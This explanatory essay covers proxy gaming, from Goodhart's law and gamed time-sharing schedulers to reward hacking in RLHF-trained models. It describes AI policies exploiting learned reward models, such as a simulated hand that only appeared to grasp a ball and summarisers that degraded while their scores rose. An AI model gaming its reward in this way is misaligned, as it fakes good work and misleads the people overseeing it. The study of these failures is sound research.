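# Proxy gaming, and whether requiring several independent conditions prevents it

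## Proxies, optimisation, and the idea of several conditions

Proxy gaming means raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. It occurs wherever people want a result that is hard to measure and reward something easier to measure instead. Economists have observed it in monetary policy, and education researchers have observed it in school testing. It now matters to developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, because much of training these models consists of raising a score.

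Suppose a school wants its pupils to understand mathematics. Nobody can observe understanding directly, so the school rewards exam marks. Understanding is the target, which is what the designer of the reward wants. The mark is the proxy, a measurable stand-in that usually goes with the target and that earns the reward. Memorising the solutions to past papers is an exploit, because it earns a pupil high marks with little understanding. Optimisation pressure is how strongly the reward selects for high marks, which ranges from almost nothing when nobody looks at the marks to a great deal when they decide university places.

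Selection alone will find exploits, even without any intent to cheat. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article from a wiki on mathematics and AI safety, illustrates this with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and estimates of their worth are typically off by about $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates are typically off by about $100. The estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, but someone who takes the action with the highest estimate will choose one of the losing five about nine times in ten, because the highest estimate is usually a large overestimate. Searching more options makes this worse, since the largest error grows with the number of options.

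### Goodhart's law and its variants

The best-known statement of the problem comes from Charles Goodhart, a British economist who spent many years at the Bank of England. He wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." His paper, *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted as Goodhart, 1984), examined Britain's troubled experience with an approach to monetary policy that the authorities had adopted in 1971. The version that most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later rewording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her "target" is the proxy, the thing that people reward.

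This can happen even when the regularity is not a fluke. *What Is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) uses the example of wedding rings. Ring sales in April correlate with weddings in June and, to some extent, with births a year or so later. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would probably achieve nothing, since couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying. The correlation depends on people behaving as they did before the policy.

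*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together. In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the target plus some noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for noise that raised them. The pupils at the top of the exam list understand mathematics well, but on average less well than their marks suggest. In the extremal variant, selection pushes the system into a region where the usual relation between proxy and target no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge that reads too low above its design speed predicts damage well on ordinary days but badly in a hurricane.

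The causal variant arises when someone's intervention changes the connection between the proxy and the target. For example, a teacher who alters the marks in the register raises the proxy without improving the pupils' understanding. In the adversarial variant, another party with its own goals responds to the measure. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and local people bred cobras to collect the money.

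Some proxies can still be useful despite these problems, and Goodhart wrote only that regularities "tend" to collapse. In a counterexample that Arbital credits to Garrabrant, the proxy and the target are positively correlated and follow a joint bell-shaped distribution. Picking the highest proxy score is then still the best available way to get a high value of the target. The result will be a little worse than the score suggests, which is the regressional effect, but it will still be good. The damaging cases require something more, such as a region of high scores where the target is absent.

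### How a language model learns from feedback

Developers first train a language model on a very large collection of documents to predict what text comes next. They then train it on examples of questions with good answers, so that it replies to a question instead of merely continuing it, and only after that do they train it with feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022.

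It starts with comparisons. People see two answers to the same request and mark the better one, since choosing between two answers is much easier than writing down a formula for a good one. Developers then use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. If the two answers receive scores a and b, the reward model implies that a person will prefer the first with probability

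P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Equal scores give each option an even chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them.

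The last step is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. The language model being trained is called the policy, because it can be seen as a rule for producing outputs. It writes answers to a batch of requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that the words of high-scoring answers become more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely. This cycle then repeats. InstructGPT's developers used about 33,000 requests to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. In this setup, each answer gets a single reward for the whole text, and the reward model replaces human judges during training. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier, which is a program or model that accepts or rejects an output.

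The school's problem recurs here. The target is an answer that serves the person who asked, and the proxy is the reward model's score. Lambert lists exploits such as long, confident-sounding answers that help no more than short ones, or rare words that raise the score because of quirks in how the reward model was fitted. Researchers call it reward hacking when a trained model games its proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines it as optimisation that systematically shifts probability towards outputs that score highly on the proxy while degrading the true objective. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and then does badly on new examples of the same task. A reward-hacking model may score just as well on new requests, because the score itself is a flawed measure of the target.

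Best-of-n selection is a simpler way to optimise against a reward model, and it leaves the policy unchanged. The model writes n answers to a request, the reward model scores them, and the user receives only the one with the highest score. When n is 1 there is no selection, and raising n increases the optimisation pressure.

To compare optimisation pressure across methods, researchers usually measure how far the outputs have moved from those of the starting model with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance. They draw answers from the optimised model, subtract the logarithm of the probability that the starting model gives each answer from the logarithm of the probability that the optimised model gives it, and average the results. If a question has only two possible answers, the starting model gives each half the time, and training raises one of them to 90%, the KL distance is about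 0.37. Swapping the two models in the calculation gives about 0.51, and this asymmetry is one reason the KL distance isn't a distance in the mathematical sense. Best-of-n sampling can make an answer at most n times as likely as before, so its KL distance can't exceed the natural logarithm of n, which is about 2.8 for sixteen answers and 6.9 for a thousand.

Many developers subtract a multiple of the KL distance from the reward, so that the policy pays for straying:

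average reward − β × KL distance.

The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point and the less freedom it has to increase the score. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still expresses optimisation effort as a KL budget relative to a reference policy, beyond which performance can level off or decline. However, KL distance isn't exactly comparable across methods. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), reinforcement learning moved further in KL distance than best-of-n did for a comparable amount of optimisation. Researchers also need a gold reward, a more trusted score that they withhold from training, to find out whether a policy is gaming its proxy. The gold reward typically rises at first and then falls as optimisation continues, and training past its peak is called overoptimisation.

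The extremal variant describes this setting well. People compare answers like those the model wrote before optimisation, and the reward model is fitted to those comparisons. Optimisation then moves the policy towards kinds of answers that nobody compared.

### Three ways of combining conditions

A school that worries about memorised papers might add coursework and an oral examination, on the theory that a pupil who can fake one of the three will struggle to fake them all. Developers of language models can likewise use several reward models or a list of separate requirements. Whether this works depends largely on how they combine the results into one reward, which can be illustrated with three pupils' marks out of 100.

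| Pupil | Exam | Coursework | Oral | Average | Minimum | At least 50 in each? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 95 | 90 | 10 | 65 | 10 | No |
| Ben | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | Yes |
| Clara | 55 | 100 | 100 | 85 | 55 | Yes |

The average is a weighted sum with equal weights. It puts Anna above Ben, although her oral suggests that she can't explain anything she handed in. A weighted sum lets a high score on one condition compensate for failure on another, and an optimiser will tend to collect points wherever they are easiest to get. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose rewards for separate rooms add up. With 1 point for the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, cleaning the kitchen alone earns as much as cleaning the other two. Errors in the weights can also reverse the ranking. If the rooms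 are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner but the robot earns one point for each, it will prefer cleaning the attic and bedroom to cleaning the kitchen alone, while the owner would prefer the kitchen.

If the reward is the minimum mark, a high mark can't make up for a low one. Anna's reward is now 10, and only a better oral can raise it. But because the reward depends only on the weakest mark, one harsh or faulty examiner can determine it. A 60 in the oral also has to mean roughly the same as a 60 in the exam. Clara ranks below Ben because of five exam marks, which doesn't seem right.

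A conjunctive rule grants the reward only if every condition holds, here a mark of at least 50 in each part. This is equivalent to requiring the minimum mark to be at least 50, but the reward ignores differences on either side of that threshold. Ben and Clara get the same reward, so neither has a reason to improve, and a pupil with 49 in every part gets no more than a pupil with 0. In training, if a policy never satisfies all the conditions at once, every answer gets a reward of zero, which gives the algorithm no information about how to improve the policy.

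Both the minimum and the conjunctive rule prevent a pupil from being rewarded for excelling on one condition while failing another. But the pupil can still game each condition separately, or find a single trick that works on all of them.

### What "independent" can mean

That single trick is why people who propose several checks usually ask for independent ones. They can mean quite different things by "independent".

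People who call checks independent often mean that different people built them. For example, if two exam boards write their papers separately, a misprint or leak at one does not affect the other's paper. But if both boards work from the same syllabus and set the same familiar types of question, a pupil who has memorised the standard solutions passes both.

Calling checks independent can also mean that they measure different things. A timed exam tests speed and accuracy, while coursework tests whether a pupil can sustain a longer argument. But a capable cousin could defeat both checks by writing the coursework and sitting the exam under the pupil's name. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate checks fail together.

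The meaning of independence that bears most directly on proxy gaming is that the checks fail on different outputs. A false pass occurs when an output meets a condition without having the quality that the condition stands for, as when a pupil who doesn't understand mathematics passes the exam. Two conditions are conditionally independent if, among the pupils who lack understanding, passing one makes passing the other no more likely. The definition is restricted to those pupils because results across the whole school should correlate anyway, since understanding helps with both tests, and that correlation is not a defect. Correlation among the pupils who don't understand is worrying. General test-taking skill could produce it, and Manheim and Garrabrant use that skill as their example of a cause that two tests share.

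One can establish who built a check and what it is meant to measure before any pupil takes it, but conditional independence depends on the pupils as well as the checks. Two checks can be conditionally independent one year and not the next, once somebody starts teaching a trick that beats both. With a language model, this change can happen at any point during training.

### Whether passing every condition delivers the target

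Requiring an optimiser to satisfy several conditions may force it to deliver the target, because each added condition rules out some exploits, until actually learning mathematics is the easiest way left to pass. This would be quite effective if the conditions' errors were independent for bad outputs. Three conditions that each wrongly pass one bad output in ten would then together pass one in a thousand.

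There are also reasons to doubt that several conditions prevent gaming. Arbital argues that optimisation pressure acts on a safeguard just as it does on the original measure, so any error in the safeguard's definition becomes a new way to score highly without meeting the target. Manheim and Garrabrant remark in a footnote that several metrics follow "similar dynamics" to one, but they don't work the case out. Some qualities may also have no condition covering them. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a finite set of measured dimensions must under-invest in the unmeasured ones.

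Skalse and colleagues have the most general result. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies such that one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. When the policy may be any random mixture of behaviours, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is constant. The theorem covers conjunctive rules, because a conjunctive rule is itself a reward function. However, it establishes only that such a pair exists somewhere among the possible policies, and training might never come near it. For a restricted, finite set of policies, they prove that proxies that are not hackable always exist. They describe their definition as conservative and leave open when a hackable proxy might still be safe under limited optimisation.

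## Time-sharing schedulers that guessed who was at the keyboard

In the 1960s, designers of operating systems ran into proxy gaming in the software that decides whose program a shared computer runs next. Until then, most people had used large computers through batch processing, handing in a program on punched cards and coming back later for the results. Getting a program to work usually took several such rounds (Walden and Van Vleck, *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)*, 2011). Fernando Corbató and his colleagues at MIT therefore built the Compatible Time-Sharing System, or CTSS, which let several people use one machine at the same time from terminals. They demonstrated it with four terminals in November 1961 and opened it to MIT users in the summer of 1963. It eventually supported about thirty users at once.

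A single processor can run only one program at a time, so CTSS switched rapidly among programs. Its scheduler picked the next program and decided how long it could run. The scheduler's target was quick service for people at terminals. Someone who has just typed a line into a text editor wants a reply within a second or so, while someone whose program will calculate for an hour hardly notices a delay of a few seconds. But the scheduler couldn't observe people or their impatience, or determine in advance how long a program would run, so it could only use proxies, such as how much time a program had used so far and whether it had been waiting for its user to type.

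### The multilevel feedback queue

CTSS used what is now called a multilevel feedback queue, a set of waiting lines ranked by priority. A software-history page from Rose-Hulman, an engineering college, reproduces the scheduler's 1965 program listing, with settings detailed enough to describe it fairly exactly.

Level 0 had the highest priority. A program that occupied 4,096 words of memory or more entered at level 3 and a smaller one at level 2, because large programs took longer to move in and out of main memory. The level also determined how long a program could run before the scheduler reconsidered it. The limit was half a second at level 0 and doubled with each level, reaching two seconds at level 2, four seconds at level 3, and a little over two minutes at level 8, the lowest level for people at terminals. If a program was still running when its time was up, the scheduler moved it to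 the end of the queue one level down. A program ran only when all the levels above it were empty, but one that had waited more than a minute moved back up one level.

Long computations therefore sank in priority and ran rarely but for long stretches, which reduced how often the machine had to move them in and out of memory. The scheduler also sorted programs automatically, by their size and their behavior so far, so the designers did not have to rely on what users said about their own programs.

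Saltzer's *CTSS Technical Notes*, a guide for the system's programmers, explains that when a program tried to read a line its user had not finished typing, CTSS put the user into a state called "input wait", and the scheduler passed over the program until the line arrived. The 1965 listing includes a setting for how many levels a program should rise after such a wait, or after a wait for the terminal to finish printing, but the setting is zero. However, a user whose program had finished and who typed a new command started again at the entry level.

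Multics, MIT's successor to CTSS, went further. Its first scheduler dated from about 1967 and had around six queues, according to *The Multics Scheduler* (Mullen, 2016). A process (a running program) joined the end of the top queue and received a short time slice called the quantum. If it was still running when the slice ended, it dropped to the next queue, where its slice was twice as long, and so on down to the "background" queue at the bottom. A process that had paused to read from the disk kept its place, but one that had paused for terminal input started over in the top queue as soon as the input arrived.

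The rule made sense for the programs that people usually ran. When a program that is waiting for a line of input receives one, somebody has just pressed return and is probably looking at the terminal. Most such requests also need very little computing, so serving them first barely delays everybody else.

### An editor and a long computation

Suppose a system has three queues with slices of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, and a program arriving in a higher queue interrupts one from a lower queue. A computation that needs ten seconds of processor time starts at time zero. It uses up its first slice at 0.1 seconds and its second at 0.3 seconds, and then runs in the bottom queue from there on.

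Meanwhile, someone using an editor types a line every two seconds, and each line takes 0.02 seconds to process. Every time a line arrives, the editor returns to the top queue, interrupts the computation and responds after 0.02 seconds. The five lines typed during the computation delay it by 0.1 seconds in total. If the scheduler had run programs in order of arrival, the first line might have waited about eight seconds.

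Now suppose the scheduler moves a program to the top queue after any terminal activity, including output. The owner of the computation adds an instruction that prints an invisible character every 0.09 seconds. The computation never uses up its first slice, so it stays in the top queue for all ten seconds. One such program delays the editor by at most a tenth of a second, which the person typing may not notice. Ten of them may delay each line typed into the editor by nearly a second, and a computation in the bottom queue that doesn't print these characters gets no time at all until they finish. The scheduler still favours programs that use the terminal, but this no longer helps the people waiting for a response.

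### Countermeasures to most scheduling rules

Designers knew about such tricks early on. In *Computer scheduling methods and their countermeasures*, Coffman and Kleinrock (1968) surveyed the scheduling rules of the day and asked how a user could get better service under each without having the kind of job the rule was meant to favour. They reasoned from the rules and did not report observations of users. The table gives their main results.

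| Rule | What earns quick service | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest job first | A short stated running time | Split the work into short jobs, or understate the running time |
| Round robin (each job gets an equal slice in turn) | Having a job in the queue | Split the work into many jobs |
| Multilevel feedback queue | Having used little time so far | Split the work into jobs of one quantum each |
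| Foreground queue with a time limit, and a background queue | Staying under the limit | Split the work, or add artificial terminal input and output |
| Most frequent communicators first | Short gaps between interactions | Issue false input/output commands |
| Small programs first | Using little memory | Break a large program into small ones |
| Bidding for priority | A high bid | Find out the other bids and go slightly higher |

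Users can get around many of these rules by splitting their work, because the rules allocate service per job and users decide how many jobs they have. Under round robin, if ten users each run one job, each gets a tenth of the machine's time. If one user splits the work into ten jobs and nobody else does, that user's share rises to ten nineteenths, or about 53%. If everyone does it, each user's share returns to a tenth, but the machine has to switch between a hundred jobs instead of ten.

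Bidding bases priority on what users pay instead of their observed behaviour. Coffman and Kleinrock pointed out that on a busy day, everybody can find the system slow and raise their bids, so they all pay more for service that keeps getting worse. They suggested that the users would then have to collude to stop this.

They also described two kinds of system in which the usual tricks could fail. The time-sharing system at the University of California at Santa Barbara asked users to declare each job as either interactive or batch. It divided time into fixed-length segments, using the first half of each to run interactive jobs round-robin and the rest to run batch jobs, to completion where possible. Suppose there are ten interactive jobs and one long computation. The computation gets about half the machine if its owner honestly declares it as batch, but only about an eleventh if the owner calls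 it interactive, because it then has to take turns with the ten other jobs. This is true even if interactive jobs also get the unused batch time.

Honest labeling benefits the batch job's owner here because each label gives access to a different queue, and the batch queue is short. Coffman and Kleinrock claimed this benefit only for cases like this, with one batch job and many interactive ones. With ten batch jobs and one interactive job, the owner of a batch job would have good reason to lie, since the interactive half of each segment would be almost empty.

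Their other exception concerns rules based on accruing cost. Each job accrues cost at some rate while it waits, and the scheduler picks the next job to keep that cost down. They wrote that splitting a job is "not usually" to the user's advantage under these rules, and that users may even benefit from grouping several jobs together so that all of them get an early arrival time. The qualification matters because when every job has the same constant rate, the rule reduces to shortest job first, and they had already recommended splitting as a countermeasure to shortest job first. Somebody must also set the rates. Coffman and Kleinrock remarked that when priorities are assigned from outside the system, a user who can influence the assignment has a great advantage, and the same would presumably hold for cost rates.

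They concluded that most of the methods had a countermeasure and hoped that somebody would find an efficient one that was immune.

### Narrowing down what counts as interaction

In October 1984, programmers on comp.unix.wizards, a Usenet group for Unix experts, discussed how a scheduler should recognise interactive programs. Rearranged, their messages form a series of increasingly strict conditions for a priority boost, with a way around each.

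The loosest condition was any terminal activity. *Load control and intelligence in schedulers* (Kuenning, 1984) quotes a message from Henry Spencer, who warned that under such a rule "all sorts of interesting programs start sprouting unnecessary terminal i/o". He knew of a large compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) that sent a NUL, a character that prints nothing, to the terminal every time it read a line of source. This kept the compiler's priority high with almost no extra work, even if nobody was at the terminal.

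Spencer proposed giving input much more weight than output. Kuenning argued that only input should earn a large boost, because input shapes people's impression of how quickly the system responds. He doubted that anyone would "babysit" a long computation by pressing the return key every second or so. Smith (1984) suggested in reply that a user could hold the key down with chewing gum and let auto-repeat generate the input.

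Price (1984) reports that a couple of years earlier, a neighbouring group at his company, Storage Technology, was running a long job on an overloaded IBM or IBM-compatible mainframe. They believed that pressing "enter" raised their priority, so they pressed it every few minutes all day to finish the job before evening. Price called the belief "mythology", though the group told him that experience had confirmed it.

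Dunn (1984) spelled out a stricter condition that Kuenning had already mentioned in passing. A keystroke should count only if it satisfies an outstanding read, meaning the program has asked for input and is waiting for it. Otherwise users could raise their priority by hitting the return key now and then. Under the stricter condition, those keystrokes would not help a long computation that never asks for input.

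However, Harris (1984) had described a way around that condition a week before Dunn's message. He recalled that Multics gave higher priority only to processes that were waiting for terminal input, so printing characters did not help. Users instead interrupted their long job, which paused it and opened a subshell, a new command prompt. The subshell met the condition by waiting for a command, and the user then typed the command to continue the job. Since the subshell and the job belonged to the same process, the job resumed with the priority that the subshell had just gained.

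These messages are recollections, and none of them includes a measurement. Price's story is second-hand, and neither he nor the people he heard it from seem to have tested whether the key presses had any effect. Spencer deliberately withheld the name of the compiler. Harris's account is the easiest to believe, because the trick follows directly from the rule Mullen describes, which returned a process to the top queue when terminal input arrived. But it doesn't establish how many Multics users did this or how much time they gained.

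Stricter conditions probably did reduce gaming by making it harder. The compiler's NULs took no effort, while the trick on Multics required someone to come back to the terminal whenever the job's priority had fallen too far. But the conditions were nested. A line that a program is waiting for is also input, and input is also terminal activity, so requiring all three conditions would have been no harder to satisfy than requiring the strictest alone.

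The conditions also relied on a single source of evidence, the user whose job was competing for the processor. That user, or a program under the user's control, produced every signal the scheduler used: the stated running time, the number and size of the jobs, the characters printed, the keys pressed and the reads that waited for them. Nobody else had to confirm that a person wanted a quick reply. On Multics, a person really was at the keyboard, answering a program that was waiting for input, but the scheduler wrongly treated the work that followed as short.

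### Two stories from textbooks

Operating-systems textbooks often illustrate the problem with two anecdotes. In one, a CTSS user with a long computation discovers that typing carriage returns at random makes it run faster, and tells his friends. In the other, a programmer has a program write meaningless characters to the terminal at short intervals so that the scheduler classifies it as interactive. The usual versions don't name the people or give a date.

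The carriage-return story is poorly supported for CTSS itself. The 1965 listing includes thirteen kinds of event that call the scheduler, such as clock interrupts, logins and changes in a user's state, but not keystrokes. A carriage return could change a user's state by completing a line that a program was waiting for, as Saltzer describes. Even then, the setting for the resulting rise in priority was zero, so the program would apparently have gained no levels. Another version may well have used a different value, since CTSS ran for twelve years and the designers presumably included the setting so that they could change it. Price's account of the mainframe shows that the behaviour is plausible, but it concerns a different machine some two decades later.

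The story about meaningless characters has better support. Coffman and Kleinrock described false input/output commands as a countermeasure in 1968, and Spencer's compiler did almost exactly what the programmer in the anecdote did. People probably used the trick, though this doesn't confirm that the incident in the anecdote happened.

### Charging for all the time a program uses

A program can game a scheduler without any terminal activity if the scheduler discards its record of how much time the program has used. *Scheduling* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2023), a textbook chapter on the multilevel feedback queue, begins with a simple version that has this flaw. Each job has an allotment, the time it may spend at one level. A job that uses up its allotment in one go moves down, but one that gives up the processor earlier, for instance to wait for a key press or a disk, stays at its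 level and gets a new allotment.

The second provision protects editors, which run briefly and then wait. But a long computation can exploit it by running for 99% of its allotment and then making a trivial request to read or write a file. The computation then returns to the same queue with a full allotment, and it can repeat this indefinitely to get nearly all of the processor's time.

The chapter's fix is to keep a running total of the time a job has used at each level. Once the job has used up its allotment, it moves down, however many times it has given up the processor. If the allotment is ten milliseconds, a program that runs for 9.9 milliseconds and then pauses has only 0.1 milliseconds left when it comes back, so it no longer gains anything by pausing early. The idea is old. A comment in the CTSS listing already describes the scheduler subtracting any time that a program has run at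 its current level.

This repair also harms programs that aren't gaming the scheduler. An editor that needs one millisecond for each key press will use up the same allotment after ten key presses and then drop in priority like any other program. The chapter's scheduler limits the harm by also moving every job back to the top queue at regular intervals. The interval is hard to choose, because long jobs may get no processor time if it is too long and interactive jobs may not get their proper share if it is too short. Solaris, a version of Unix, raises priorities about once a second by default.

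Charging for all processor time at a level also doesn't stop users from splitting their work. New jobs still enter at the top level, so a user who divides a computation into many short jobs gets a new allotment for each, as Coffman and Kleinrock described. To prevent this, the scheduler has to charge the time to the user instead of the job.

### Shares for users and groups

Root (1986) recalled in *4.2bsd kernel auto-nicing, scheduling (long)* that the default scheduler on Rutgers University's DEC-20 computers in the 1980s boosted the priority of jobs receiving terminal input and favoured interactive jobs in other ways. Under heavy load, the text editor Emacs ran very well, but compiling a program took very long. The results were disastrous, since every student had to compile something eventually. The university switched to a scheduler that tracked each user's average share of the processor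 and raised or lowered their priority depending on whether they had received less or more than a fair share. Emacs became a little slower, but people got their work done. Root concluded that most users expect an equal share of the machine.

Nobody at Rutgers seems to have been gaming the old scheduler. Its proxy was too narrow, because a student waiting for a compilation is also waiting at a terminal. Giving each user a share also happens to remove the benefit of splitting work into several jobs, since ten jobs get the same total share as one, at least as long as users can't open extra accounts.

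Multics had moved to shares in 1975, though for groups rather than individuals. Customers such as the universities of Bristol and Bath, which pooled their budgets to buy one machine, wanted guarantees. Mullen, who wrote the scheduler, describes it as a system of credits. For every second of processor time used, the scheduler divided one second of credit among the groups according to their percentages. The group with the most credit ran next, and the scheduler deducted the time it used from its credit. A cap on saved credit kept a group that had been idle all morning from taking over the machine in the afternoon.

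But a guaranteed share of the processor does not guarantee a quick response. Mullen explains that if a system divides its users among four queues and gives each queue a quarter of the processor, response times under heavy load will be four times worse than with a single queue. The effect appeared during testing, so he added a special queue for processes that had just received terminal input and served it before the others. This brought back the old proxy, but limited how much a group could gain from it. The first time slice was short, and the system deducted it from the group's credit as it did all other processor time. Terminal input could therefore bring a group's turn forward, but Mullen says it rarely took the group over its percentage.

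### Processor time was a proxy too

Charging for all processor time and giving each user a share both require knowing how much time a program has used. For decades, operating systems only estimated it. Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson explain in *Stop Polling! The Case Against OS Ticks* that general-purpose systems had used periodic clock interrupts, called ticks, since the late 1960s. At each tick, the system regained control, checked which process was running and updated its record of time used.

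This works reasonably well as long as programs start and stop at times unrelated to the clock. A program that uses a third of the processor will be running at about a third of the ticks. But suppose the ticks are ten milliseconds apart and a program starts just after one, runs for nine milliseconds and pauses just before the next. It uses 90% of the processor, and the system records none of it. The program appears to have been waiting the whole time, and many schedulers treated such programs as interactive and gave them high priority.

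The same researchers, Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson (2007), found in *Secretly monopolizing the CPU without superuser privileges* that most major general-purpose operating systems were vulnerable to such a "cheat attack", which requires no special permissions. They traced the vulnerability to how the systems measured processor time, combined with how they used those measurements to set priorities. Then-recent changes meant to support interactive programs had made the problem worse, and some systems had simple safeguards that were easy to circumvent. The researchers also wrote a Linux patch that removed the vulnerability with negligible overhead.

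Linux later adopted a new scheduler that measures processor time in nanoseconds instead of counting ticks. *Questions about process statistics* (wy11, 2017), a message to the Linux kernel mailing list, credits this exact accounting with closing the gap in the scheduler. The message also reports that the statistics Linux gave other programs still seemed to be updated only at ticks. A monitoring program that relied on them might miss a process that ran between two ticks. This is one programmer's reading of the code, not a test, but it illustrates how fixing a measure in one place can leave the old one in use elsewhere.

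Exact accounting worked because the operating system can measure processor time directly. It starts and stops every process, so it only has to read a sufficiently precise clock at those moments, and a program cannot distort the measurement by choosing when to pause. The operating system has no comparable way to measure whether a person is waiting.

### Measuring interaction with the user

Even an exact record of processor time is a poor guide to who is waiting when interactive programs need a lot of computing. In *Process Prioritization Using Output Production*, Etsion, Tsafrir and Feitelson measured processor use on a Linux desktop. Emacs used 0.2% of the processor, but the action game Quake used 97%, about as much as compiling the Linux kernel (94.7%) or running a test program that only did calculations (99.8%). A scheduler that favoured programs with low processor use would treat the game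 as background work, even though someone was playing it.

They also tried counting how often a program gave up the processor voluntarily, which might have identified programs that wait for people. Emacs did so in 99.6% of cases and the calculating program in 0.5%, as hoped. But the film player Xine did so in 83.1% of cases, the compilation in 81.6%, and Quake, with a person playing, in 14.3%. No threshold would put both Quake and Xine on one side and the compilation on the other.

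Xine needed about 40% of the processor to play one film clip. When four calculating programs ran alongside it, the standard scheduler gave it only about 20%, and its frame rate fell by more than half.

Etsion and colleagues therefore measured interaction directly. They modified the X server, the program that passes key presses and mouse movements to Unix applications and draws their output on the screen. The modified server recorded whether each application had recently received input. It also divided the number of pixels the application had changed in the last second by the size of its window, counting only changes the user could see. The system passed these ratings to other processes the application worked with and discarded them after eight seconds. With this scheduler, Xine kept all the processor time it needed no matter how many calculating programs ran beside it.

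This comes much closer to the target than low processor use does. It also stops programs from gaining by printing invisible characters, a problem the participants in the 1984 thread would have recognised, because those characters change no pixels. But a program still controls what it draws. Because the formula divides by window size, a tiny window that repaints fully 25 times a second gets the same output rating as a full-screen film at 25 frames a second. A program running a long computation could open such a window in a corner of the screen, where it would be visible but useless.

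Etsion and colleagues were concerned instead with how to compare applications that produce different kinds of output, such as occasional lines of text and continuous animation. They thought output production probably could not be the only metric and recommended combining it with others.

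## Reward models that training learned to exploit

A reward model is a proxy learned from people's choices, unlike the schedulers' proxies, which their designers wrote by hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained reward models for simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers trained the reward model and the policy at the same time.

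A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for backflips, but it produced less elegant flips than the comparisons did.

### A hand that only appeared to grasp a ball

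The method also produced an exploit that became a standard example of proxy gaming. Researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand instead moved between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to be holding the ball. The evaluators saw only the video and preferred these clips. OpenAI reports in a post that the researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. The post gives no figures for how often the trick occurred before or after this change.

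A perfectly accurate reward model would not have prevented this, because the evaluators preferred the wrong clips. But a reward model can also fail when every comparison is correct. In some of their experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human evaluator with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher game score. When they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the policy for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had captured only part of what the game rewards, because the early comparisons covered only the kind of play seen early in training. The researchers concluded that people need to keep providing feedback as the policy changes.

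### Summaries that got worse as their score rose

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the same approach to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. Their target was the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens (words or word fragments). The proxy was the score of a reward model trained on comparisons by hired labellers, and the reward also included a penalty on KL distance from the starting model.

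This worked well with moderate optimisation. Labellers preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

The researchers then tested the effect of optimising more or less strongly against an earlier version of the reward model. They trained several policies with different KL penalties and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' preference for them increasingly fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually summaries with higher reward-model scores were worse.

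One of these policies reached a KL distance of 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the two policies the researchers used for their main results. It summarised a post about a broken fridge as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and went on in the same style. Its summaries of other posts, about a hobby, a workplace and a job search, reused the same odd phrases and often ended with a plea for help. Stiennon and colleagues noted that these summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts.

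The learned proxy was nevertheless better than ROUGE, the usual automatic measure, which scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. Under best-of-n selection, quality peaked earlier with ROUGE than with the learned proxy, and at a much lower level. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only to imitate people, but about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from a policy trained with feedback.

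The larger reward model's agreement with labellers also fell, from about 70% to 62%, but the labellers' agreement with each other fell from about 71% to 60% on the same two sets of summaries. Much of the decline may therefore have come from the summaries being harder to tell apart, rather than from exploitation of the reward model.

### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold reward model

Measuring overoptimisation precisely requires many reliable judgments of quality, and human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI therefore used a large reward model in place of people. This gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3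 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

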